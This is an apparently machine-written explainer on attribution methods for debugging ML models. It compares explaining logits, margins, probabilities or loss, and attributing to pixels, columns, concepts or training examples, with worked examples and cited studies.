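# What to attribute when debugging a model: input features, loss or concepts

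## What does an attribution method explain, and in terms of what?

Attribution methods explain the behaviour of machine-learning models. Each one takes a single number the model computes, such as its score for "pneumonia" on a chest X-ray, and divides the credit for it among a set of things, such as the pixels of the image. Engineers use the resulting scores mainly for debugging, to work out why a prediction went wrong or whether a model that does well in tests does so for a bad reason. Dozens of methods exist, and they often give conflicting scores for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many of these conflicts to methods that compute different quantities.

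In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested them on X-rays from a third in Indiana. The model trained on both systems reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH, but 0.815 on those from Indiana. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it.) The likely reason is that 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were positive for pneumonia and only about 1% of the NIH ones, so a model could do well by identifying where an image came from. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate classifier named the right hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It responded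 strongly to the small metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture, which often differ between hospitals.

The token was probably not the only clue to the hospital. On an average NIH image, about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the source with 95% confidence. The best evidence that the models used the hospital to predict pneumonia comes from resampling the data, not from a heatmap. When Zech and colleagues gave Mount Sinai and NIH the same rate of pneumonia, the models performed almost equally well on images from those two hospitals (0.739) and from Indiana (0.732). When they set the rates at 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for NIH, performance rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals' images and fell to 0.641 on Indiana's.

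Now take an engineer who inherits such a model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine her with a finished classifier of knee X-rays that relies on a hospital tag to detect arthritis, and nobody has told her about the tag. She asks for an explanation of the model. She might mean:

- which parts of this X-ray raised its score for arthritis;
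- why the model chose arthritis over a healthy knee, which is a comparison of two scores;
- what made this diagnosis wrong, which depends on the correct answer as well as on the image;
- how much hospital tags matter to the model in general, wherever in the image they sit;
- which training images gave the model the habit, so that she can remove or repair them.

All of these are fair readings of "explain this model", and a good answer to one can be useless for another.

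### The explained quantity

The number that an attribution divides up is the explained quantity. For a classifier there are four common candidates. The model first computes a raw score for each class, the logit, written $z_c$ for class $c$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose the knee classifier gives logits of 3 for arthritis, 1 for fracture and 0 for a healthy knee. The probabilities are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A margin is the logit of one class minus the logit of another, so arthritis has a margin of 2 over fracture and 3 over a healthy knee. The loss measures how wrong the prediction is, given the correct class $y$, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$. The loss is 0.17 if the patient has arthritis and 3.17 if the knee is healthy. The logits, probabilities and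 margins are the same in both cases, because only the loss depends on the correct class.

A probability close to one can barely change even when the model loses much of the evidence for its prediction. With two classes, the margin equals the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives an example in which two cues support the same prediction. Removing one cue lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so an attribution of the probability would make that cue look unimportant.

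An attribution of the loss also has to specify the data on which the loss is computed. Training loss is the loss on the examples the model learned from, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the sum of these losses small. Held-out loss is the loss on examples kept out of training. To build models with known faults, Adebayo and colleagues paste an "MGH" hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children before puberty in a bone-age dataset, then train as usual. A model that relies on the tag gets a low training loss, and also a low held-out loss if the held-out images are tagged by the same rule. This is roughly what happened with the pneumonia models, whose weakness showed only on data from another hospital system. To interpret a held-out loss when debugging, one therefore needs to know where the data came from.

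### The units

The other choice is which units receive the scores. These can be pixels, table columns, words, concepts or training examples. In principle one can combine any explained quantity with any units, and an attribution is hard to interpret until both are clear.

Confusingly, the literature uses the word "target" for both choices. The *Integrated Gradients* page of the Captum library's documentation uses "target" for the index of the output to explain. In *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, a tutorial for the pytorch_grad_cam library, the "target function" returns the number to explain, but the "target layer" is the part of the network whose activations the explanation refers to. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) treats each sentence of a model's response as an "attribution target". Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, draws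 the same distinction as here, between the "unit of attribution" and the "target functional", but then uses "attribution target" for the question as a whole. The terms "explained quantity" and "units" avoid the ambiguity.

The choice of units can change which parts of the prompt appear most important. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) applied attribution to a language model's short answers to 120 questions. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on both the prompt and the tokens already written. When both could receive credit, the model's own earlier output received 29% of it and the user's question 25%, with most of the rest going to formatting tokens. A reader could easily conclude from this that the prompt hardly mattered. Nguyen then held the earlier output fixed and made it ineligible for credit.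 This also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens by importance. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the previous one, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

### Three ways to score input features

Write $f(x)$ for the explained quantity at an input $x$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_d$. The simplest score for feature $i$ is the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

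The gradient with respect to an input feature measures how fast the explained quantity changes when that feature changes very slightly. The gradients over the pixels of an image form a basic saliency map. The gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, so it can miss a feature that matters a great deal if small changes to that feature do nothing. For example, the gradient of the two-class probability is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the margin. At $p = 0.989$ that factor is about 0.011, so the gradients of a confident prediction almost vanish.

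Integrated gradients deal with this by looking further afield. They need a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the features being absent:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's average by the difference between its input and baseline values. Common baselines for images are a black image, an average image and a blurred copy of the input. For a language model trained to fill in masked words, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token, because training has made it stand for "no information at this position". Captum uses zeros if the user doesn't supply a baseline, and it is easy to forget that this is also a choice.

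The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it shares out the winnings of a group among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the explained quantity when only the features in the set $S$ are present. Then

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i^\pi\big)\Big]$$

where the sum runs over all orders $\pi$ of the features and $P_i^\pi$ is the set of features that come before $i$. In words, the Shapley value is the average effect of adding the feature, over all the orders in which one could add the features. An absent feature can take its baseline value. Alternatively, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, average the model's output over the values that absent features could have, so their starting point is the model's average prediction. They also proved that, once the meaning of absence is settled, Shapley values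 are the only additive scores with three properties that most people would want. One is that a feature's score never falls when the model changes so as to depend on it more. The price is computation, since an exact answer needs $v$ for all $2^d$ sets of features, which is already about a million for 20 features. In practice people mostly sample.

An example extended from one in Sarpong and Commey shows how the three compare. Let $x_1$ be the strength of a hospital tag and $x_2$ the strength of a shadow on the lung, both equal to 1 in the image being explained. The model's output is either $x_1x_2$ or $x_1x_2^2$.

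| Method | Baseline | Scores (tag, shadow) for $x_1x_2$ | Scores (tag, shadow) for $x_1x_2^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| Shapley value | (0, 0) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 0) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

All of these numbers are correct. Integrated gradients and Shapley values differ on the second model because gradients reflect the steeper response to the shadow, while the Shapley calculation only switches features fully on or off. The last row matters most for debugging. Its baseline is an image with the tag but no shadow, so the tag gets no credit, even though the output would be zero without the tag. An engineer who took her baseline from other images from the same hospital could miss the fault she was looking for.

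### The sum rule

Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley values both obey a sum rule. The scores add up to the output minus the baseline output:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Shapley values obey this rule because the successive changes in output add up to the total change, whatever order the features are added in. Integrated gradients obey it by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Plain gradients do not obey it. In the table they sum to 2 and 3, while the output differs from its value at the zero baseline by 1. The rule is also called completeness, efficiency or local accuracy. With Lundberg and Lee's version of absence, the average prediction replaces $f(x')$.

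The rule lets each score be read as a share of the total. It also provides a check on the arithmetic, since software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, and Captum can report the discrepancy. But the rule fixes only the total, not how it is divided among the scores, as the table shows. How closely the scores satisfy the rule is also a poor guide to whether their ranking is useful. Nguyen found large violations in a language model that routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The median discrepancy was 56% of the total with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. The rankings still beat random ones on 91% of the tokens explained, in a test that deletes the highest-scoring tokens and measures the effect.

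All three formulas take $f$ as given, so changing the explained quantity affects every score. Nguyen attributed the logit, log-probability and probability of the same output token, using the same model and prompts. The rankings of the prompt tokens correlated at 0.57 for logit and log-probability, 0.62 for logit and probability, and 0.47 for log-probability and probability. At any single input, the gradient of $p$ is $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$, so the last two quantities would give the same ranking. Integrated gradients, however, collect gradients along a path on which $p$ changes, so the two versions weight parts of the path differently. Numerical error may account for part of the reordering, because the figures come from the same model that violates the sum rule. Scores depend on the explained quantity whatever the exact figures, so *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as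 a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares methods only when they explain the same number.

### Concepts, training examples and a common framework

Attribution methods can score concepts as well as input features. A concept is a property that a person can name, such as stripes or "hospital tag", represented as a direction in the model's internal activations. Researchers typically find this direction using example images. The concept's score measures how much the explained quantity depends on that direction, so the engineer can ask about tags in general without specifying pixels.

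Attribution methods can also score training examples. *TRAK* (2023) defines data attribution as giving each training example a score for its importance to a chosen output, such as the loss on one prediction. The most literal method removes an example and retrains the model. Other methods, such as influence functions, estimate the result with less compute. In *Concept Influence* (2026), the quantity being explained can be any differentiable function of the model's weights, such as the loss summed over a whole test set.

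*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of attribution: to input features, to training data, and to model components such as neurons or layers. Separate communities developed them, but the techniques are largely the same. The paper finds methods based on perturbation, gradients and linear approximation in all three.

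| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | cover part of the image and run the model again | remove an example and train again | alter a neuron's activation and run the model again |
| Gradients | differentiate the output with respect to each pixel | compare the loss gradients of a training example and the test example | differentiate the output with respect to each activation |
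| Linear approximation | fit a linear model that predicts the output from the visible parts of the image | fit one that predicts it from the choice of training examples | fit one that predicts it from the components left switched on |

Shapley values appear in every column, with pixels, training examples or neurons as the players. This is good evidence that the choice of units is separate from the choice of technique. It also means that a technique's known problems carry over from one kind of unit to another. For example, removing one unit at a time misses interactions, whether the units are pixels or training images.

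Concepts fall outside the three categories. They are most similar to components, since both are inside the network, but a concept starts from a person's idea of what might matter and can be spread over many neurons, whereas a neuron exists whether or not anyone has named it. For debugging, that difference is large enough to treat concepts as separate units.

Zhang and colleagues also don't distinguish methods by the quantity they explain. They define all three problems as attributing the same output $f(x)$, but in the methods they describe, the quantity tends to change along with the units it is attributed to. Basic gradient maps attribute the probability or log-probability of a class, whereas gradient methods for training examples use the loss on the test example. An engineer who compares a heatmap with a list of influential training images has therefore usually changed both the quantity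 and the units, so if the results seem to conflict, she cannot tell which change is responsible.

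## Should the explained number be an output, a margin or the loss?

At a single input, the loss and the margin usually give similar feature rankings, but a single logit can give a misleading one. The loss becomes more useful when an attribution averages over several baselines or many examples, because it then separates features that improve predictions from those that only change them.

### The gradient of the loss

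Take a model that predicts a number $f(x)$ when the true value is $y$, with squared loss $L = (f(x) - y)^2$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = 2\big(f(x) - y\big)\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For squared error, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the output times $2(f(x) - y)$. This factor is the same for every feature, so the loss ranks features by gradient size exactly as the output does. Suppose the prediction is 4 and the output's gradients for two features are 3 and 1. If the true value is 3, the loss gradients are 6 and 2. If it is 10, they are −36 and −12. The true value affects how steep the loss is and which direction reduces it, but not which feature ranks higher.

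For a classifier, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k$, and the first term contributes −1 for the correct class. So

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k \big(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]\big)\nabla_x z_k$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The knee classifier with logits of 3, 1 and 0 makes a bad mistake if the knee is healthy. The weights on the three logit gradients are then 0.84 for arthritis, 0.11 for fracture and −0.96 for a healthy knee. These weights add up to zero, apart from rounding, so the formula can also be written as a sum over margins:

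$$\nabla_x L = -\sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,\nabla_x (z_y - z_k)$$

With only two classes, the single wrong class $o$ has probability $1 - p_y$, which leaves

$$\nabla_x L = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x (z_y - z_o)$$

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the gradient of the margin, reversed and scaled by $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The loss gradient therefore shrinks as $p_y$ rises, and at $p_y = 0.99$ it is a hundredth the size of the margin's. The scaling is the same for every pixel in an image, so it dims the saliency map without reordering the pixels.

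With more than two classes, the loss combines several comparisons. For the healthy knee, 88% of the weight is on healthy against arthritis and the rest is on healthy against fracture. An engineer who attributes the margin between healthy and arthritis would therefore get a similar map, and she would know which comparison it shows. When a model spreads probability over several wrong classes, the loss map is harder to interpret.

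The blend is closely related to the log-odds of the correct class, $\log\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}$, whose gradient is the average of the margin gradients, weighted by the probabilities of the wrong classes. Several common choices turn out to be multiples of it:

| Explained quantity | Multiple of the log-odds gradient | At $p_y = 0.5$ | At $p_y = 0.9$ | At $p_y = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
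| Cross-entropy loss | $-(1-p_y)$ | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| Probability | $p_y(1-p_y)$ | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |

At a single input, plain gradients of the output probability, the margin and the loss rank the features identically. With integrated gradients, the rankings can differ because the loss gives more weight to the part of the path where the model is wrong, while the probability gives more weight to the part where it is uncertain.

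### Why subtracting the true value does not help

Idé and Abe (2023) prove in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* that three of the most widely used attribution methods give the same result whether they are applied to the prediction $f(x)$ or to the error $F(x) = f(x) - y$, with $y$ held at the observed value. In their setting, a model predicts a quantity such as a building's energy use, and a large gap between the prediction and the meter reading suggests a fault.

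Integrated gradients depend on the model only through its derivatives. Since $y$ does not change with $x$, $\partial F/\partial x_i = \partial f/\partial x_i$ everywhere on the path, so $F$ and $f$ get identical scores.

Shapley values depend on differences between sets of features. Subtracting $y$ lowers the value of every set by the same amount, so

$$\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - y\big] - \big[v(S) - y\big] = v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

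and again every score stays the same.

The third method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It samples points $x^{(n)}$ near the input and fits a linear model to the outputs there, with a penalty that favours few non-zero coefficients. The coefficients $\beta$ are the scores. To explain the difference, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(f(x^{(n)}) - y - \beta_0 - \beta^\top x^{(n)}\big)^2 + \nu\lVert\beta\rVert_1$$

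The penalty does not apply to the intercept $\beta_0$, so replacing $\beta_0$ with $\beta_0 - y$ accounts for $y$ and leaves the best $\beta$ unchanged.

All three methods compare the model's outputs at different inputs, so any constant term cancels. The explanation of a building's energy use is therefore the same whether the meter reading matched the model's prediction or was ten times as high. This also follows from the sum rule, because the scores for $F$ add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, which does not contain $y$. Idé and Abe's remedy, likelihood compensation, instead looks for a nearby input that would make the observed value as likely as possible.

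The theorem covers the signed difference, not the squared loss. Expanding the square gives $f^2 - 2yf + y^2$, and the Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values, so

$$\phi_i(L) = \phi_i(f^2) - 2y\,\phi_i(f)$$

The true value now affects the scores. Whether it affects their ranking depends on the model and the baselines.

### A worked example

Let $f = 3a + b$, with input $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ and true value 3. The prediction is 4 and the squared loss is 1. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, the four sets of features give these values:

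| Features present | Output | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 9 |
| $a$ only | 3 | 0 |
| $b$ only | 1 | 4 |
| both | 4 | 1 |

Each feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the loss over the two orders in which the features can be added. Adding $a$ changes the loss by −9 if it comes first and by −3 if it comes after $b$, so its Shapley value is −6. Adding $b$ changes the loss by −5 if it comes first and by +1 if it comes after $a$, so its Shapley value is −2. The output scores, 3 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, give the same ranking and the same ratio.

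This happens for every model that simply adds up separate contributions from its features. Let $d_i$ be the change in output due to feature $i$, and let $e' = f(x') - y$ and $e = f(x) - y$ be the errors at the baseline and at the input. If the features already present have changed the output by $D$, then adding feature $i$ changes the squared loss by

$$(e' + D + d_i)^2 - (e' + D)^2 = d_i\,(2e' + 2D + d_i)$$

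Each other feature comes before $i$ in half of the orders, so on average $2D$ equals the sum of the other features' contributions. The bracket then averages to $2e' + \sum_j d_j$, which is $e' + e$. So

$$\phi_i(L) = d_i\,(e' + e)$$

One baseline gives one multiplier for all features, here $-3 + 1 = -2$. Unless the multiplier is zero, the ranking can't change.

We can add a second baseline, $(1, 3)$, where the output is 6. Feature $a$ has the same value there as in the input, so it has no effect. Feature $b$ lowers the output from 6 to 4 and the loss from 9 to 1.

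| Baseline | Multiplier | Output scores $(a, b)$ | Loss scores $(a, b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | −2 | 3, 1 | −6, −2 |
| $(1, 3)$ | 4 | 0, −2 | 0, −8 |
| Average of both | | 1.5, −0.5 | −3, −5 |

Attributing the output makes $a$ three times as important as $b$, but $b$ is more important if we attribute the loss instead. This is because $b$ raises the output by 1 from one baseline and lowers it by 2 from the other, so its effects on the output partly cancel. Both changes bring the prediction closer to 3, though, so the reductions in loss add up. Such cancellation is common in practice because Lundberg and Lee's version of Shapley values averages over many reference inputs, and the model's predictions for them often lie on both sides of the true value.

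If the features interact, the ranking can reverse even with a single baseline. Let $f = 2a + 2ab$, with the input $(1, 1)$, the baseline $(0, 0)$ and a true value of 1.5. The output scores for $a$ and $b$ are 3 and 1, but the loss scores are 1 and 3. Adding $b$ to $a$ raises the output from 2 to 4, further above the true value, which adds 6 to the loss.

In the first example, both features got negative loss scores even though the prediction was wrong. The scores add up to −8 because the loss is 9 at the baseline $(0, 0)$ and 1 at the input. They explain why the loss is 1 rather than 9, but someone debugging the model wants to know why it is 1 rather than 0. To find out, she needs a baseline where the prediction is right, such as $(1, 0)$. The loss scores are then 0 and 1, so the whole loss is attributed to $b$.

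### Attributing performance over a whole dataset

Averaging over examples has a similar effect to averaging over baselines, since each example has its own true value. Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) used this in *You Mostly Walk Alone* to test models that predict where a pedestrian, vehicle or player will move next. Developers had credited these models' good results partly to reasoning about how people and vehicles interact. Makansi and colleagues computed Shapley values for the prediction error, with the moving object's past trajectory and each of its neighbours as the features. They dropped a neighbour by cutting its connection to the object in the model's graph of the scene, and dropped the past trajectory by replacing it with a stationary one.

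For each scene, they took the contribution of the most helpful neighbour, then averaged over scenes. On three standard benchmarks, the result was close to zero and about the same as for a random agent inserted into the scene. The random agent serves as a control because the largest of several noisy scores tends to be positive even if no neighbour helped. On SportVU, a dataset of basketball games, real neighbours contributed much more than random ones.

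A simpler check supported the same conclusion. The table shows the average distance between the true path and the closest of several predicted paths for Trajectron++, one of the models. These errors can be compared only within a row.

| Dataset | Error with neighbours | Error without neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| ETH-UCY (pedestrians) | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Stanford Drone Dataset (campus traffic) | 1.35 | 1.35 |
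| nuScenes (city driving) | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| SportVU (basketball) | 4.86 | 6.62 |

Attributing the predicted path could have missed this. A neighbour that bends the path left in one scene and right in another has a large effect on the output in both, even if it improves neither prediction.

Makansi and colleagues point out that a score near zero can mean either that the neighbours had little influence on where people went or that the model failed to learn that influence. The basketball results show that the same kind of model can learn interactions when they matter enough, so the low scores are probably at least partly due to neighbours having little influence in the benchmarks.

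Attributing the loss can hide a spurious correlation. A hospital tag lowers the loss on images from the hospitals in the model's training data, so the tag would look like a helpful feature. You would see it raise the loss only on images from other hospitals.

### Why a single logit is ambiguous

Many attribution tools explain the logit of one class by default. A logit has no fixed zero point, however. Add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit, and the softmax gives

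$$\frac{e^{z_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{z_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{z_c}}{e^{g}\sum_k e^{z_k}} = p_c$$

The probabilities, the loss and their gradients stay the same for every input. The gradient of each logit, though, changes by $\nabla g$, and $g$ can be any function. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". Margins don't have this problem, because $g$ cancels when one logit is subtracted from another. In the cross-entropy gradient, $\nabla g$ cancels because the weights add up to zero.

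Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered VGG19, a standard image classifier, by adding the same term to all of its logits. The term was ten times the total activation in the top-left position of the last pooling layer, and adding it left the model's probabilities exactly the same. They then made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the activations of a late layer. Their examples were the classes "soccer ball" and "maze" for a soccer picture, and a dog for another picture. In all of them, the heatmaps for the altered model's logits lit up the top-left corner, while the heatmaps for its probabilities did not change.

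To someone debugging a medical classifier, a heatmap that highlights one corner looks just like evidence that the model relies on a hospital tag. Here that conclusion would be wrong, because the corner has no extra influence on the prediction. Further training would not remove the added term, because the loss does not depend on it. Lerma and Lucas suggest that, for the same reason, a milder version could arise by accident in ordinary training, though they do not show that it does.

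Logit gradients from ordinary models often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because a classifier's logits can be read as a rough model of the images themselves. On this reading, if all classes are equally common, $z_c$ is, up to a constant, the log of how likely the image would be among images of class $c$. Its gradient shows what makes the image typical of that class. A margin is the log of the ratio between two such likelihoods, and its gradient shows what favours one class over the other. For example, the general outline of a knee might make an X-ray more typical of both arthritic and healthy knees, so it would appear in both logit maps and largely cancel in the margin.

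To test this, they trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra objective that made this implicit model of the images more accurate. The gradients became more structured and better at identifying important pixels, but classification accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Making the implicit model less accurate had the opposite effect. So a clear, plausible logit map may reflect what the model has learned about the images more than how it distinguishes the classes.

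The problem also affects tests of attribution methods. A common test deletes the pixels with the highest or lowest attribution scores and measures how much the output changes. If the output is a logit, the test has the same ambiguity, so Srinivas and Fleuret advise measuring the change in probability or accuracy.

Gradients of the loss or a margin can still be unreliable. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that two nearly identical losses can have very different gradients. For example, adding $0.001\sin(10000x)$ to any function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10. Methods that compare outputs at well-separated inputs are much less sensitive to such ripples.

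### Logits and margins in language models

Some recent methods for language models still explain a single logit. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) traces the logit of a chosen next token back through the network to its input tokens and internal components. It starts from the logit rather than the softmax probability because the gradient of the softmax vanishes when the model is confident, and because errors in approximating the softmax would spread through the rest of the calculation.

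However, the method misses components that work by lowering the logits of competing tokens. Suppose one component in the knee classifier lowers the fracture logit from 1 to −1 and leaves the others alone. The arthritis logit is still 3, so the component gets no credit. Yet the probability of arthritis rises from 0.84 to 0.94, and its margin over fracture doubles from 2 to 4.

Jantsch and colleagues saw signs of this in a task where the model must work out which of two people named in a sentence receives something. They switched off all the attention heads and neurons, then restored them in order of their scores. With about 0.001% restored, the probability of the right name rose above 140% of its normal level. It fell again as components that worked against the answer were restored. On this task, simply ranking attention heads by activation strength scored 92.9 on a combined measure of how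 well the top-ranked components preserve or disrupt the answer, against 86.9 for their method. Jantsch and colleagues attribute the dip partly to the use of logits and partly to approximation error. A margin would include the competing token without going through the softmax. They suggest a similar change but do not test it.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compares a margin with the loss more directly. The method learns to rank a language model's components. At each step it keeps the components near the top of the current ranking and replaces the activations of the others with those from a contrasting prompt. It then adjusts the ranking to preserve the original answer. The researchers could measure preservation in different ways, so they trained the method on ten tasks with several objectives, including the cross-entropy loss and the margin of the original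 answer over the contrasting prompt's answer.

| Training objective | Margin preserved (CPR) | Answer preserved (compactness) |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1.67 | 0.52 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 1.26 | 0.52 |
| Margin passed through a sigmoid | 1.19 | 0.53 |

The margin scores clearly highest on CPR, but CPR is an average of preserved margins, so training on the margin directly optimizes the test score. CPR also has no upper limit. On one set of school science questions, the margin objective scored 3.29, meaning that on average the selected components gave a much larger margin than the full model. Compactness measures how often the original answer still beats the other one, with extra weight on small sets of components. The three objectives scored almost the same on it, so the choice hardly mattered for finding a small set that preserves the answer. Arora and colleagues write that the margin generally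 seems best on both measures, but the compactness scores do not support that.

### When confidence hides the evidence

The factor $1 - p_y$ is harmless when it scales every score equally, but in training-data attribution it often scales them unequally. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that score a training document by comparing two gradients with respect to the model's weights, one for a question and one for the document. The document's gradient is an average over its tokens, and each token has its own factor of $1 - p$. A token that the model now predicts with 99% confidence gets a hundredth of the weight it would have with the log-odds, even though it may well be the token that states the fact the question is about.

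To check this, they needed questions whose sources they knew. They fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value, and asked about each fact in wording that appeared in none of the documents teaching it. A good method should rank those documents first. In one test there were 50 documents for each of 50 facts, plus an equal number of distractors that copied the wording of the questions. The researchers measured recall, the share of the correct documents that the method found. For a simple method that takes the dot product of the two gradients, the results were:

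| Loss used for the documents | Average over all tokens | Average over the ten highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Making both changes raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods and all versions of the benchmark. For one question about a made-up sorting rule, the names of the items being sorted scored highest under cross-entropy, and a correct document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With the log-odds, the words that stated the outcome scored higher, and the document rose to 12th.

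The comparison changed the loss only for the documents and always used the log-odds for the question. Because each answer was a single token, switching the question to cross-entropy would only have multiplied all the scores for that question by the same number.

Yu and colleagues also ran a more practical test. On an existing benchmark of factual questions, they removed the highest-ranked training documents, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy fell. A larger fall means the method was better at finding documents the model depended on. For the TRAK method, the largest removal cut accuracy by 8% with the original scores and by 40% with the log-odds. TRAK is a particularly clean test case because it already uses log-odds gradients, then multiplies each document's score by one minus its average token probability to approximate cross-entropy. Yu and colleagues only had to leave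 out the multiplication. Choosing only the top ten tokens, which had helped so much with the invented facts, made little difference here.

The log-odds work better even though the model was trained with cross-entropy, probably because the cross-entropy gradient at the end of training no longer reflects the token's earlier effect on the weights. The model predicted the token badly when it was first trained on the fact, so the token had a strong effect on the weights. By the end of training, the model predicts the token well and the gradient is almost zero. The evidence is limited to questions with one-token answers. On the invented facts, a standard search algorithm that only matches words also did well, so an engineer looking for the source of a distinctive phrase might do best to start with a text search.

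## What should you attribute when the data are a table?

When the data are a table, the columns are natural units of attribution, and the loss on new rows is often the most useful quantity to explain. The main difficulty is that columns tend to be correlated, so the scores depend on what the method substitutes for a column it removes.

### Why columns make good units

A column means the same thing in every row. A patient's age is always in the "age" column, so an engineer can compare that column's attribution scores between patients, plot them against age, or add them up over the whole dataset.

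In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) trained a model to predict the risk of death over twenty years for 14,407 Americans, using 79 columns of medical and personal data. They computed Shapley values for every person. Blood protein had little effect on the prediction on average, but for a few people a high level raised the predicted risk a great deal. A systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted log-risk by anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. Most of this variation came from age, because high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people, and a doctor can check whether that pattern makes sense.

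Column scores can also match people's intuitions, at least for very simple models. Lundberg and colleagues asked 33 people to divide the blame for a "sickness score" among fever, cough and headache. The answers agreed with Shapley values in all 12 cases. But each score depended on only two of the symptoms, and the researchers assumed for the comparison that the symptoms were uncorrelated.

### What replaces a missing column

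Lundberg and Lee's version of Shapley values averages the output over possible values of the missing columns, usually taken from other rows. There are two ways to draw those values. Let $x_S$ be the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ the values drawn for the missing columns. Independent removal ignores the known values when it draws the missing ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

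Conditional removal draws only values that occur together with the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

For example, if a row is for a pregnant patient and the "sex" column is missing, independent removal will sometimes fill in "male", while conditional removal will not. Many papers call independent removal "interventional" or "marginal", and conditional removal "observational". Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the columns are independent.

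Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give a small example of how much they can differ. A model has two input columns, $a$ and $b$, but its output is $b^2$ regardless of $a$. Almost all rows are either $(1, 1)$ or $(1, 2)$, in equal numbers, so the average output is about 2.5. The row to explain is $(5, 5)$, which is very rare and has an output of 25.

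| Columns known | Output with independent removal | Output with conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| $a$ only | 2.5 | 25 |
| $b$ only | 25 | 25 |
| both | 25 | 25 |
| **Shapley values $(a, b)$** | **0, 22.5** | **11.25, 11.25** |

With conditional removal, knowing that $a = 5$ identifies the row, which also gives $b = 5$, so the column the model doesn't read gets half the credit.

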